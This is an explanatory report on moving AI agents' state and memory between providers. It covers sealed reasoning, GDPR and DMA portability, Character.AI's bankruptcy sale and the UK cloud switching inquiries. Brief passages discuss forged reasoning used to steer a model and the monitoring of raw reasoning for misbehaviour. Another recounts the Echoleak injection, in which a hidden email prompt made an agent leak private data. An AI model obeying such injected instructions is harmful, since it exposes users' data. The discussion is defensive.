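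A customer that accepts the defaults at OpenAI or Google and keeps no log of its own is likely to fail all five. The insurer can avoid much of this by turning off storage, running its own search tool, downloading its files and logging each step before compaction. It should then pass export and replay in Earendil's sense. The successor would have the facts of the claim, but not the first model's private reasoning.

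The deletion requirement is harder to meet in full. Even with storage off, OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and customers need its approval to avoid this. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for Fable 5.2 unless it expressly authorizes an exception. These copies may not count under a strict reading of the test, since the session does not depend on them, but an insurer with sensitive health claims would still care about them.

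No setting at OpenAI or Anthropic passes inspection, because neither company will return the raw reasoning. This also affects the audit test. In *The text in Claude Code's “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs that Claude Code had saved on his computer. He expected to find the model's reasoning, but found a 600-character signature and no text.

This damages an audit more for some questions than for others. An insurer can justify refusing a claim by pointing to the policy wording and the database record, without knowing the model's reasoning. It would have more trouble explaining why the agent treated two similar claims differently. Readable reasoning would help, although a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe what produced its answer.

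### Why providers seal reasoning

Privacy is one good reason to give the state to the customer instead of storing it. With storage off, OpenAI can decrypt the reasoning in memory, use it for the next reply and keep no copy. A hospital that must not leave records on outside servers can still run a long session this way. Earendil accepts that this is better than compulsory storage, but objects that plain text would work equally well.

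Anthropic's answer to that objection is that reasoning can contain private information, and encryption keeps a shared or leaked transcript from exposing it. The rest of the transcript is readable, so encryption protects only information that appears nowhere else. That can still be important, for example if the model considered whether a customer was committing fraud and then dropped the idea.

Protecting models against copying is a stronger argument for encryption itself. A competitor that collects enough of a model's reasoning can use it to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. The original developer would have paid for the research, and the imitation need not include its safeguards. Anthropic explains that tying reasoning to an account makes it harder for distillers to move harvested transcripts to new accounts after a ban. A provider also can't easily make an exception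 for honest customers, since a distiller would pose as one. As a result, when honest customers switch providers, their new agent can't read the old one's reasoning.

Safety is another argument for encrypting reasoning. Anthropic withholds some passages on safety grounds. It also uses the signature to verify that Claude wrote the reasoning it receives back, which prevents customers from inserting forged thoughts to steer the model. A signature on readable text could prove authorship just as well, so preventing forgery does not by itself justify encryption. A better argument is that developers want to monitor raw reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If customers could read it, developers would be under pressure to train it to look presentable, which might make it less informative.

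It is also debatable whether a customer should expect to own the agent's reasoning. When a claims handler resigns, the insurer keeps the case file but not the handler's thoughts. However, the insurer can ask the handler before they leave why they wanted a second photo, and it did not pay separately for the handler's thoughts, as a customer may for an agent's reasoning.

These arguments apply mainly to reasoning. They hardly explain why a provider should withhold the passages a hosted search finds, though licences with search companies may limit what it can pass on. They also don't explain why compaction should leave customers without a readable summary of their own tool results. OpenAI could return a summary with the sealed item and leave out the private reasoning.

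### What retained state is worth

Providers also keep state because it makes agents cheaper and better. Google says that reusing text it has already processed lowers costs. OpenAI has published a result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that an agent must work out without instructions. Scores depend on how efficiently the agent plays compared with people.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares two ways of running the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With this setup, the model scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of cutting them, the score rose to 38.3% and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens,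 the units in which providers count and bill text.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. But François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, accepted general-purpose settings like these as fair if all API users can use them and testers report the settings and cost. His reply appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize has since run both kinds of test itself on a newer model, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the gap is again large. The standard software lets the model carry forward notes it writes for itself in readable text. The alternative preserves OpenAI's sealed reasoning and uses compaction.

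| Reasoning effort | Readable notes | Sealed state and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the run with sealed state also cost about a third less. These results are good evidence that an agent should keep its working state, but weaker evidence of what a customer loses by switching providers. The standard software discards the model's reasoning after every action, whereas a customer that switches loses it once, and the new agent then starts building its own. A puzzle game also has no case file to consult, while most of what matters in an insurance claim is in documents.

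The results compare keeping the state with discarding most of it, so they also don't show that the state has to be sealed. Readable reasoning might well give the same benefit. In the bottom row, reasoning effort was set to none, so there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose by more than 60 points. Most of that gain probably came from a fuller history of the game, which a customer could log in plain text.

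A customer can therefore stay portable without giving up performance if, while it stays with the provider, it sends the sealed items back and also keeps a readable log. Mozilla AI recommends roughly this, treating the provider's state as a temporary optimization and not as the authoritative record. It cautions that a plain-text handover reconstructs the first model's reasoning rather than transferring it.

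### The end of OpenAI's Assistants API

When OpenAI retired its Assistants API, customers had to migrate even if they stayed with OpenAI. An "assistant" was a stored object that combined a model, instructions and tools, and a "thread" was a conversation stored on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company gave developers exactly one year's notice on 26 August 2025, and OpenAI removed the API on schedule.

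A year's notice is generous for this industry. OpenAI promises at least six months for its generally available models, and sometimes only about two weeks for previews. But this migration took much more work than changing a model's name. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* told customers to recreate their assistants as "prompts" and their threads as "conversations". They also had to write code for tasks the old service had handled, such as running the tool loop and trimming long histories. Microsoft gave its Azure customers the same August deadline for rewriting their agents, and provided a search of their usage logs to find any they had forgotten.

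On 3 June 2026, less than three months before the old API closed, OpenAI announced that it would also shut down reusable prompts on 30 November. It now tells customers to put the prompt's content into their own application code. Customers who had promptly followed the earlier advice had to migrate a second time, but the new approach gives them control of the instructions.

Before the shutdown, OpenAI said it would not provide an automated tool for converting stored threads and recommended starting new chats in the new system. For older chats, it offered a short sample script that copied a thread's messages one by one but not the separate records of tool calls. Because of a mistake, the script also never added images to the new messages, so a customer that used it unchanged would have lost them without seeing an error. OpenAI's current guide has a corrected version, but the call that retrieves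 the old messages no longer works, so customers can now restore only what their own software saved.

OpenAI's data-retention documentation still lists threads among the objects the company keeps until the customer deletes them. That entry may be out of date, but if it is accurate, OpenAI holds conversations that the customers who created them can no longer retrieve through the API.

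## Moving an assistant's memory under data protection law

A company that loses access to its old conversations has to rely on its contract, but a private person in the European Union can also invoke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which includes a right to move personal data from one company to another. Lawmakers wrote this right before AI assistants had memories, and it fits some parts of a memory much better than others.

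Suppose Clara, a translator in Ghent, has used one company's assistant every day for a year. The assistant stores her old chats and a list of notes that it consults before answering. According to the notes, she is allergic to penicillin, wants drafts in British English, has a sister who is getting divorced, and tends to be anxious before deadlines. Clara now prefers a rival product and would like it to have all this information from the start.

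### The conditions in Article 20

The right to portability in Article 20 (reprinted in dataprotection.ro's *Rights of the data subjects*) lets people receive the personal data they have "provided to a controller" and pass it to another controller. A controller is an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, here the assistant's supplier. The main official interpretation is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016). The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party as the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, later endorsed the guidelines (EDPB, *Guidelines on the right to data portability under Regulation 2016/679, WP242 rev.01*). They don't bind courts and never mention AI assistants, so applying them to Clara's notes takes some guesswork.

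The data must be personal and concern Clara. Nearly everything in her assistant's memory qualifies, but the note about the divorce also concerns her sister. The Working Party tells companies not to read this condition too narrowly. A telephone subscriber, for instance, can obtain call records that include other people's details. Clara can therefore take the note with her, but the new supplier may use her sister's data only to serve Clara, not for its own purposes, such as marketing. By the same logic, it should not train a model on the note, although the guidelines do not discuss training.

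Article 20 also requires that the supplier process the data on the basis of Clara's consent or a contract with her. If she signed up for an assistant that remembers things, the contract should cover its memory. Article 20 does not cover data processed only on other grounds, such as a legal duty or the company's own "legitimate interests". The Working Party gives the example of a bank's checks for money laundering. An assistant supplier might similarly argue that Article 20 does not cover its abuse monitoring data. That argument would be harder to defend for the notes that personalise Clara's answers, since those are part of what she signed up for.

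Processing must be automated, which excludes most paper files and no AI assistant.

### Provided, observed and inferred data

The hardest condition is that Clara must have "provided" the data. The Working Party counts as provided whatever a person knowingly submits, such as an address typed into a form. It also counts what a service observes while the person uses it, such as a search history, an activity log or the heartbeat a wearable device records. It excludes what the company infers or derives from either kind of data, such as a credit score or a user profile.

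*The Article 29 Working Party Issues Final Guidelines*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, calls the inclusion of observed data one of the most controversial elements of the draft guidelines. According to 7wData's *European Commission, experts uneasy over WP29 data portability interpretation*, the Commission wrote to the regulators because it feared they had interpreted Article 20 too broadly. The final guidelines still included observed data.

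Applied to Clara's assistant, the distinction gives roughly this result:

| What the supplier holds | Where it came from | Can Clara take it under Article 20? |
|---|---|---|
| Her message "I'm allergic to penicillin" | She provided it | Yes |
| A CV she uploaded | She provided it | Yes |
| The times of her chats | The service observed them | Yes |
| The note "User is allergic to penicillin" | The assistant reworded her message | Probably |
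| The assistant's replies | The assistant wrote them, partly from her data | Unclear |
| The note "Does her best work late at night" | The assistant generalised from the times | Probably not |
| The note "Anxious before deadlines" | The assistant inferred it from her tone | Probably not |

Entries like the reworded allergy are the most common kind, and their legal status is the least settled. A strict supplier could argue that its model wrote every note, so the whole list is derived data. The guidelines exclude personal data that a company creates through "a personalisation or recommendation process", which is a fair description of a memory feature. But under the same guidelines companies should interpret "provided by" broadly, and the exclusion is for the results of analysing someone's behaviour. Turning "I'm" into "User is" hardly counts as analysis. Clara therefore has the better argument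 about the allergy note, but a weak one about the note on her anxiety.

Losing the inferred notes may not matter much while the chats still exist, because Clara can export her messages and the new assistant can draw its own conclusions from them. If she or the supplier has deleted the chats, the inferred notes may be all that is left of them. The Working Party confirms that a company need not keep data longer than usual in case someone later asks to move it.

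The conclusions that Article 20 does not cover can also be the most sensitive. New America warns that agents may infer and store patterns in a user's mood, stress and decision-making, and that users often cannot see what an agent remembers. Clara might be glad not to pass on the note about her anxiety, but she can only make that choice if she knows the note exists.

### The file and the transfer

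The supplier must provide the data in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format". If an industry has no common format, the Working Party recommends open ones such as JSON or CSV, with enough metadata to explain the data. Its example of an unsuitable format is an email inbox delivered as PDFs, which would probably be too hard to reuse. A file that only the old supplier could decrypt, like the sealed items that model providers return to business customers, would presumably fail too, because the guidelines list deliberate obfuscation as a hindrance.

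The rules don't require two suppliers to use the same structure. One may store a memory as a sentence with a date, and another as a score attached to a topic. Each could export a legal JSON file that the other's conventional import software cannot interpret. A language model can often work out what the fields in an unfamiliar file mean, so Clara's new assistant might still be able to use the export, though it could misread some of it.

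Article 20 gives Clara the right to take her data with her. She can also ask her old supplier to send the data directly to the new one, but only "where technically feasible". Neither company has to make its systems compatible with the other's, and the new supplier does not have to accept the data. If a technical obstacle prevents the transfer, the old supplier has to explain it to her.

The old supplier normally has a month to respond, which it can extend to three for a complex request, and it normally cannot charge. A month is a long time for an assistant Clara uses every day, since its memory will have changed by the time the file arrives. Exporting the data doesn't delete it. She can keep using both products, but she has to make a separate request if she wants the old supplier to erase her data.

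### Asking for the inferences under Article 15

Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access, covers more of the memory. It entitles Clara to a copy of the personal data the supplier processes about her, whether she provided them or the assistant inferred them, and regardless of the supplier's legal basis. The Working Party points people to Article 15 for the inferred data that portability leaves out.

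The right of access sets looser requirements for the file. If Clara makes her request electronically, the supplier has to answer in a "commonly used electronic form", but the form does not have to be machine-readable, and the supplier does not have to send anything to a competitor. A PDF of all her notes could be a valid answer. The first copy is free, and the supplier may charge a reasonable fee for further copies.

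This difference matters much less for an assistant than for most software, because Clara can upload the PDF to the new product and ask it to read the notes. An access request may therefore transfer more of her assistant's memory than a portability request, even though it was designed to let people check what companies know about them. She would benefit from making both requests and explicitly naming the assistant's notes, so that the supplier cannot easily reply with only her account details and chats.

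Both rights are limited by the rights and freedoms of others, which can include trade secrets. A supplier might object that its notes reveal how its memory system chooses what to keep. On portability, the Working Party said that a company can send the data in a form that leaves the secret out, and that business risk alone does not justify a refusal.

### Export and import tools

Most people who switch assistants will use a download button or copy some text, and never write to a privacy officer. *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users’ Data in the AI Age*, published by Tech Policy Press, complained that most chatbots offered some kind of export and none accepted an import. Claude and Gemini have since introduced imports. The user pastes a prepared request into the old assistant, asking it to write out what it remembers, and then pastes the answer into the new one.

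The pasted answer is short and easy to check, but a language model wrote it, so it may omit notes, merge them, or add something plausible that was never there. It also tends to lose the source and date of each note. "Allergic to penicillin" and "anxious before deadlines" may appear equally certain, with nothing to show that Clara stated one and the old assistant guessed the other. An address she gave last January may be listed beside the one she gave in October, without a date on either.

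A full chat archive avoids these errors because it contains her own words, but twenty exchanges a day at 300 words each come to about 2.2 million words a year. The new assistant would have to search or condense the archive, making its own choices about what matters. Proposed common formats for memory would address part of the problem by recording a date and a source for each entry.

Even a complete file would not carry over the old assistant's access to Clara's calendar and email, or her practice in phrasing requests for the old model.

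Imports also carry a security risk. New America describes the Echoleak incident, in which a prompt hidden in an email caused an agent to leak private information from earlier conversations. If a similar instruction had gotten into Clara's saved notes, a careless import would copy it into the new product. Tech Policy Press acknowledges the risks of imports but considers them probably no worse than those AI companies already deal with. That seems right as long as the new assistant treats imported notes as information about Clara and never as commands.

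### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) has a stronger portability rule, but it applies only to "gatekeepers", very large companies that the Commission has designated for particular services. Article 6(9), quoted in the Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Data Sharing Obligations Under the DMA* (2024), requires them to provide "continuous and real-time access" to data that users provide or generate through their activity. Users can authorise another company to collect the data free of charge. *EU digital laws mapping the interplays* points out that, unlike Article 20 of the GDPR, the rule applies whatever the company's legal basis for processing.

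This would be a large improvement for Clara, because her new assistant could collect her data directly and stay up to date while she tried both products. It is less clear whether she would get the old assistant's conclusions. They result from her activity in a sense, but a supplier could argue that its model generated them. The European Commission and EDPB (2025) have drafted joint guidelines on how the DMA right complements Article 20, but had not yet adopted them as of April 2026.

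| | GDPR Article 20 | GDPR Article 15 | DMA Article 6(9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Controllers relying on consent or contract | All controllers | Gatekeepers, for designated services |
| The assistant's inferences | Mostly excluded | Included | Unsettled |
| What Clara gets | A machine-readable file | A readable copy | Continuous access |
| Transfer to a rival | If technically feasible | She passes the copy on herself | To any company she authorises |
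| Applies to a standalone AI assistant in late 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, lists seven gatekeepers and 23 designated services, including Google Search, WhatsApp and Windows. The DMA can cover virtual assistants, but none of the 23 services is designated as one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is a gatekeeper. The Commission said it would assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants, but no designation appears to have followed by early December. ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, notes that a standalone AI application stays outside the law, however large it grows, unless it fits an existing category.

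Assistants built into a designated service are a harder case. The Commission is monitoring AI tools inside such services. If an assistant is an integral part of Google Search, for example, Article 6(9) may cover what a user does with it. The user would then have weaker rights over the same question typed into a separate app.

Two other recent decisions affect AI assistants but do not give users a right to move an assistant's memory. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. The Act requires risk assessments and audits but does not oblige OpenAI to transfer anyone's ChatGPT memory. *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports a demand under the DMA that Google give rival AI agents broader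 access to Android by July 2027. This access could let Clara's new assistant do more on her phone, but the assistant would still start with no information about her.

So far, the DMA helps people move data into AI assistants but not out of them. In a staff paper accompanying the review, the European Commission mentions Fabric, a service that collects people's data from the large platforms and turns it into context they can share with AI agents. Clara could use such a service to give her new assistant her Amazon purchases and Google searches, but not the record of her year with the old one.

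The same paper reports "thousands" of end users of these tools across all the gatekeepers' platforms and around 40 outside companies that have connected to them. A designated service normally has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so even 100,000 people would be about 0.2% of the users of one such service. The Commission thinks many people are unaware of their rights under the DMA. It is also possible that few people have had a good reason to move an old search history, whereas an assistant's memory is useful to the next assistant on the first day. These figures cover the DMA, but many of the tools were first built in response to Article 20, so the figures give little reason to expect heavy use of that older right.

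### Memory built up at work

Clara also works two days a week for a translation agency, where she uses an assistant on the company's account. After a year it has learned how she checks a contract, which ambiguities she raises with a client and which she settles herself. She then takes a job elsewhere and would like to bring what it has learned with her.

Clara would have to ask the agency, because the agency is normally the controller and the supplier only works on its instructions. Her rights are also weaker at work than at home. The Working Party thinks that employees can seldom consent freely, because of the employer's power over them, so portability usually depends on a contract with the employee. Pay records may qualify, but an employer may well process an assistant's notes on the ground of legitimate interest, and Article 20 would then not cover them.

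In *The enterprise agent portability problem is coming*, Crimmins, a privacy manager at the games company SEGA of America, argues that this could make it harder for people to change jobs. Crimmins accepts that professionals have always left some knowledge with their colleagues, but argues that an agent can keep a stable record of how someone makes decisions, whereas a trained colleague goes on to think independently. The employer keeps that record, and the professional has to rebuild it at the next job. Crimmins is making a prediction and offers no evidence yet that this has stopped anyone from moving.

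He proposes that "the organization retains its data, while the professional retains their structured approach to thinking". This works for simple entries. Clara could take "check defined terms before translating the clauses" and leave the agency its client list. But suppose the assistant has a note to check the liability clause first in a certain client's contracts, because that client once lost a lawsuit over one. Someone would have to rewrite the note to separate Clara's method from the confidential lawsuit before she could take it, and the agency has little reason to pay for that work.

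Crimmins also suggests that the law may come to treat these records of professional reasoning as inferred data. In the EU, Clara could then ask to see them under Article 15, as inferences about her, but the right to data portability in Article 20 would not cover them. The agency could also remove its clients' secrets from her copy.

The agency also has a good claim, since it needs the memory to continue the work after she leaves. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because portability copies the memory and leaves the original in place. The main obstacle is confidentiality, and it is much easier to handle by keeping client facts apart from working habits as the notes are written than by separating them in someone's last week.

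If Clara had used her personal account for the agency's work, the supplier would have to give her the export, including clients' secrets. The agency would then have to rely on her employment contract to stop her from using those secrets.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy sale

Users' data can also move without their asking. Character.AI runs chatbots that play characters, which many people used as friends or confidants. The company behind it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its assets up for sale.

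On 2 December, Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition the winning bidder for its consumer platform, with a bid of over 32 million dollars. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the buyer is a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that user information will transfer with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

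Such a sale continues the service better than anything Article 20 offers. The buyer gets the models, apps and chats together, so a character should behave much the same after the sale as before. But the users didn't choose the buyer, and what they told the chatbots is part of the platform's value to the buyer.

The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked the court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy sale to appoint a privacy ombudsman. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had requested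 on the use of the data. Later in November, 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale. They said the company had more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

Under the announced terms, no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer. This protects teenagers' privacy, but a 16-year-old who wants to keep a year of conversations cannot take them to the new owner. The protection also depends on the company knowing which users are under 18. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the company may have had no legal right to some of the data used to build its models. Excluding children's accounts from the sale does not remove their conversations from a model that has already learned from them. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models.

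The company expects to complete the sale around 31 December. Adults who do not want the new owner to have their chats would need to have them deleted before then, because downloading a copy leaves the original on the platform.

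## What the UK cloud inquiries found about the cost of switching

A legal right to a copy of its data helps a customer only if it can afford the rest of the move. Figures for these other costs are hard to find for AI agents, but two British regulators spent almost three years collecting such figures for cloud computing, the rental of processing, storage and software tools in a supplier's data centres.

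In its *Cloud services market study* (2023), Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, worried that customers with complex requirements might find it very hard to leave their provider. In October 2023 it referred the market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the national competition regulator. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded in July 2025 that competition was not working well. UK customers had spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had 30–40% of the market for basic infrastructure, and Google, in third place, had 5–10%.

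The CMA drew on customer records from these three providers, written questions to large customers, meetings with them, and interviews by the research firm Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *Cloud Services Market Investigation Qualitative Customer Research* (2024) helps explain why customers stay, but such interviews can't show how many stay for each reason. The CMA relied on spending records for its counts. Its *Appendix I* notes that survey respondents may misunderstand terms such as "multi-cloud", the use of several cloud providers at once.

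### How many customers switch

The CMA found that about 0.1% of customers switch provider each year, which its summary reports as "less than 1%".

The CMA's *Appendix H* explains how it identified customers that switched providers. AWS, Microsoft and Google supplied the names and annual spending of customers that spent more than $1,000 a year. The CMA looked for customers whose spending with one provider fell by 85% from one year to the next, then searched for the same names in the other two providers' records. It counted a switch only if the customer's spending with those two rose by at least 60% of the amount it had cut.

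| Year | Customers | Full switches | Share of customers | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 36,310 | 41 | 0.11% | 0.008% |
| 2021 | 42,325 | 38 | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| 2022 | 47,031 | 41 | 0.09% | 0.13% |

"Less than 1%" is true, but it can lead readers to imagine a rate ten times too high. ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’*, a news report on the decision, gave the figure as "around 1%".

The method probably undercounts switches. It misses customers that moved to or from smaller providers such as Oracle and IBM, companies whose names differ too much between two sets of records to be matched, and most moves that took longer than a year. It also misses any company that moved one application and kept the others in place. The CMA asked readers to rely on the general magnitude, not the exact figures. That seems fair, because even if the method had missed nine switches in ten, the true rate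 would still be just under 1%.

Most of the switchers spent less than the average customer. The CMA suggested that they had simpler systems or were only trying a provider out. In 2022, the last year covered, however, the 41 switchers moved an average of about $221,000 each, while the average customer in the records spent about $152,000, so at least one fairly large customer must have moved.

### Charges for moving data out

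Cloud providers call their transfer fees egress fees. They charge these fees per gigabyte, usually with a free monthly allowance and lower rates for larger volumes.

The CMA could not judge these fees by what customers had paid, because if a fee deterred everyone, no one would have paid it. Its *Appendix M* instead calculates what each UK customer of the three providers would have paid, at list prices, to move all its stored data once. The published results are ranges because the exact figures are confidential. For the average customer, the fee would have been less than 5% of annual cloud spending if spread over a typical three-year contract, and no more than 10% if paid in a single year. The smallest customers generally faced the highest fees relative to their spending. Depending on the provider, between 10% and 30% of customers would have paid more than 5% of a year's spending at once.

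Microsoft and AWS objected that many customers negotiate discounts. The CMA agreed that discounts would lower the estimates but said other factors would raise them, such as having to copy some data more than once during a move. It did not determine the net effect, so the estimates are only a rough guide to the size of the fees.

Customers disagreed about how much egress fees mattered. In the CMA's *Appendix O*, one large customer doubted that the fees would be among the top ten considerations in a decision to switch. Another had never seen them exceed 0.5% of its monthly bill and said that the main burden of switching was time and effort. But a customer with petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) called them a significant obstacle, and a company moving from Google to AWS chose which data to take based on the fees. Jigsaw found that customers generally did not see egress fees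 as the main barrier to switching and cited technical problems more often.

In its final decision, the CMA still calls these data transfer fees a key commercial barrier. It argues that customers mention the first obstacle they meet. If a company's engineers estimate that a move would take a year, nobody goes on to price the data transfer, even though the fee alone might have deterred the company. This is a good reason not to dismiss the fees, but it also implies that abolishing them would not get that company to move, because the move would still take a year of engineering.

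Egress fees matter more to a company that wants to use two clouds together, because it would pay them repeatedly. One customer told Jigsaw that it would pay ten times as much in egress fees this way as it would for a single switch.

### Rebuilding, skills and spending commitments

Each cloud provider has its own features and interfaces, so an application that uses one provider's database, login and messaging services needs new code before it can use another's. Tech Monitor, reporting on the customer interviews, listed differences in interfaces, authentication methods and development platforms among the factors that discouraged customers from using several clouds.

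The time this work takes is the best available indication of what it costs. The CMA's *Appendix N* collects customers' accounts, some of completed moves and some of moves they had only planned or considered:

| Customer | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Start-ups, according to Jigsaw | A few weeks |
| A customer that had expected one month | About three months |
| A customer that complained of poor outside support | About four months |
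| A large supermarket | Over a month for the simplest applications, over a year for the most complex |
| A US business moving from Microsoft to AWS | March 2023 to September 2024, as scheduled |
| A financial institution | 12 months, occupying about 1,000 employees |

By a rough calculation, egress fees are small next to the cost of labour. If the financial institution's move took only a fifth of those employees' time, and each cost £50,000 a year, the labour would come to £10 million. A one-off egress fee of 5% of annual cloud spending would match that only if the institution spent £200 million a year on cloud services.

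Customers also typically run the old and new systems side by side until they trust the new one, so they pay for both. Jigsaw heard that staff then spend a long time learning to use the new cloud efficiently. The CMA lists three further disincentives to switching: a lack of transferable skills among customers' staff, delays in sending data between clouds, and poor information from providers on how to overcome technical problems. The CMA does not quantify these in its summary.

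Of the barriers to switching, the two regulators differed most on committed spend agreements, which give customers a discount for promising to spend a minimum amount over a set period. Ofcom's *Cloud services market study final report* raised the concern that the structure of these discounts encouraged customers to put all or most of their work with one provider. The CMA found the agreements widespread and accepted that they influence where customers place their work. But it concluded that they did not harm competition in their current form, because rival providers could profitably compete against them.

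That conclusion is about the whole market. A company that leaves partway through its commitment may still lose its discount or owe the rest of the money it committed, and it has to include this in its own exit cost. One customer that was at first broadly satisfied with its provider later told the CMA that the provider was putting more emphasis on deals that rewarded growth and drove "greater lock-in".

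The CMA objected to Microsoft's software licences. AWS and Google can pay Microsoft more for products such as Windows Server than some of Microsoft's own cloud customers pay, and they pass on at least part of the difference. A company that depends on this software may therefore pay more on a rival's cloud than on Microsoft's, even if the move itself goes well.

### The dispute over low switching

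In its reply to the CMA's provisional decision, AWS (2025) described cloud computing as one of the most competitive and best-functioning parts of the British economy. If so, customers may stay because they are content, and a low switching rate is no cause for concern.

Between January and March 2024, Google, AWS and Microsoft each began waiving egress fees for customers who were leaving, but few customers took up the offer. AWS, which had more than half a million customers, called the number of enquiries insignificant and concluded that customers were satisfied with its data transfer service. Microsoft argued that if the fees had been a meaningful barrier, many more customers would have used the waiver.

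The CMA replied that low uptake had several possible explanations. Egress fees might not influence the decision to switch, or technical barriers might deter customers even when the transfer was free. Some customers might not know about the offers. One customer was paying the standard charges while switching, apparently without using its provider's free programme. Large organisations also take time to decide, and many reconsider their cloud provider only when a contract comes up for renewal.

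The conditions were restrictive too. Customers had to apply in advance and normally had 60 days to finish, although many moves take months. Microsoft paid the credit only after a customer completed the transfer and cancelled all its subscriptions. AWS and Google based their credits on the amount of data stored, so the credits would not cover a customer that had to transfer some of it twice.

The CMA added that easier switching can help customers who never switch, because a provider may offer them better terms to keep them. It considered the uptake figures inconclusive.

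The low uptake of free transfers supports the companies' argument about fees, because it suggests that fees alone were not stopping many customers who were otherwise ready to switch. It is much weaker evidence that customers were satisfied, since a customer facing a year of rebuilding would ignore a free transfer even if it disliked its provider. Satisfaction does explain part of the low uptake, as some customers told the CMA that they had never considered switching because their provider met their needs.

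The CMA also found that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns from cloud services substantially above their cost of capital, which is hard to reconcile with strong competition. It did not estimate how much customers were overpaying, but it calculated, as an illustration, that prices 5% above a competitive level would cost UK customers about £500 million more a year.

### Free exits and the commitments of March 2026

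The three providers introduced free exits worldwide in 2024, more because of EU regulation than the UK inquiry. The EU's Data Act was beginning to restrict switching charges, while the CMA's inquiry still had more than a year to run.

The inquiry imposed no remedies itself. It recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigations into whether Microsoft and AWS have "strategic market status" in cloud services, a designation that would allow the CMA to impose binding rules on them. The Balanced Economy Project's *Cloud giants are found to be harming UK competition*, a campaign group's response from July 2025, complained that the CMA was showing no sense of urgency.

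The board made its decision in March 2026, and it did not open a cloud investigation. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, a law firm's commentary, describes the alternative it chose. The terms are in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026):

| Subject | Before | Commitment for UK customers |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for a free exit | 60 days at Microsoft, 90 at AWS | 180 days at both |
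| Leaving a single service | Free at AWS only | Free at both |
| Regular transfers between clouds | At cost on Microsoft's standard network | At cost at both, including Microsoft's premium network |
| Legal status | Company policy | A right in the customer's contract |

Both companies also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, and to give competitors a clear way to request technical information. Microsoft offers its longer exit period and free exits from a single service only to customers using its UK data centres.

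The CMA wrote that the effect on customers' choice "remains to be seen" and that both companies had to do more to help customers manage applications across clouds. Because it saw no material progress on Microsoft's licences, it decided to investigate Microsoft's business software formally, beginning in May. The CMA says such an investigation can take up to nine months, so a decision could come as late as February 2027.

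Enforcement of the commitments is also weak. Customers can rely on the new terms in their contracts, but if either company neglects its other promises, the CMA would have to open the formal investigation it decided against in March. Those other promises are often vague. AWS, for example, undertook to "continue to develop" a tool for managing several clouds and to keep improving its documentation. The promises on fees are the firmest, specifying the number of days and the routes they cover, but customers mentioned fees less often than technical problems.

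The board planned to review progress in six months, around the end of September 2026. Both companies agreed to supply figures on how many customers use the new terms. Those figures should be more informative than the earlier ones, because 180 days is long enough for many of the moves customers described, though not for the financial institution's.

### What applies to AI agents

In 2025 the CMA concluded that AI had not yet materially changed competition between cloud providers. It found that AI features played a limited part in customers' choice of cloud, but expected them to become more important. It also thought that AI could make egress fees matter more by increasing how much data customers store.

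One customer wanted to use Microsoft's AI service on documents stored with AWS and expected to pay heavily to send them back and forth. Another thought egress fees would push a company that relied on Microsoft to use it for AI as well, even if the company preferred Google. Customers also told the CMA's researchers that they feared AI services would entrench the technical differences between clouds, according to Tech Monitor.

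By March 2026 the CMA was paying more attention to agents. It called their arrival in workplace software "a pivotal moment" and wanted customers to be able to combine AI tools from different suppliers. It welcomed the two companies' support for MCP and A2A, open protocols for connecting agents to tools and to one another. It also expected AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work needed to switch, "at least to a degree".

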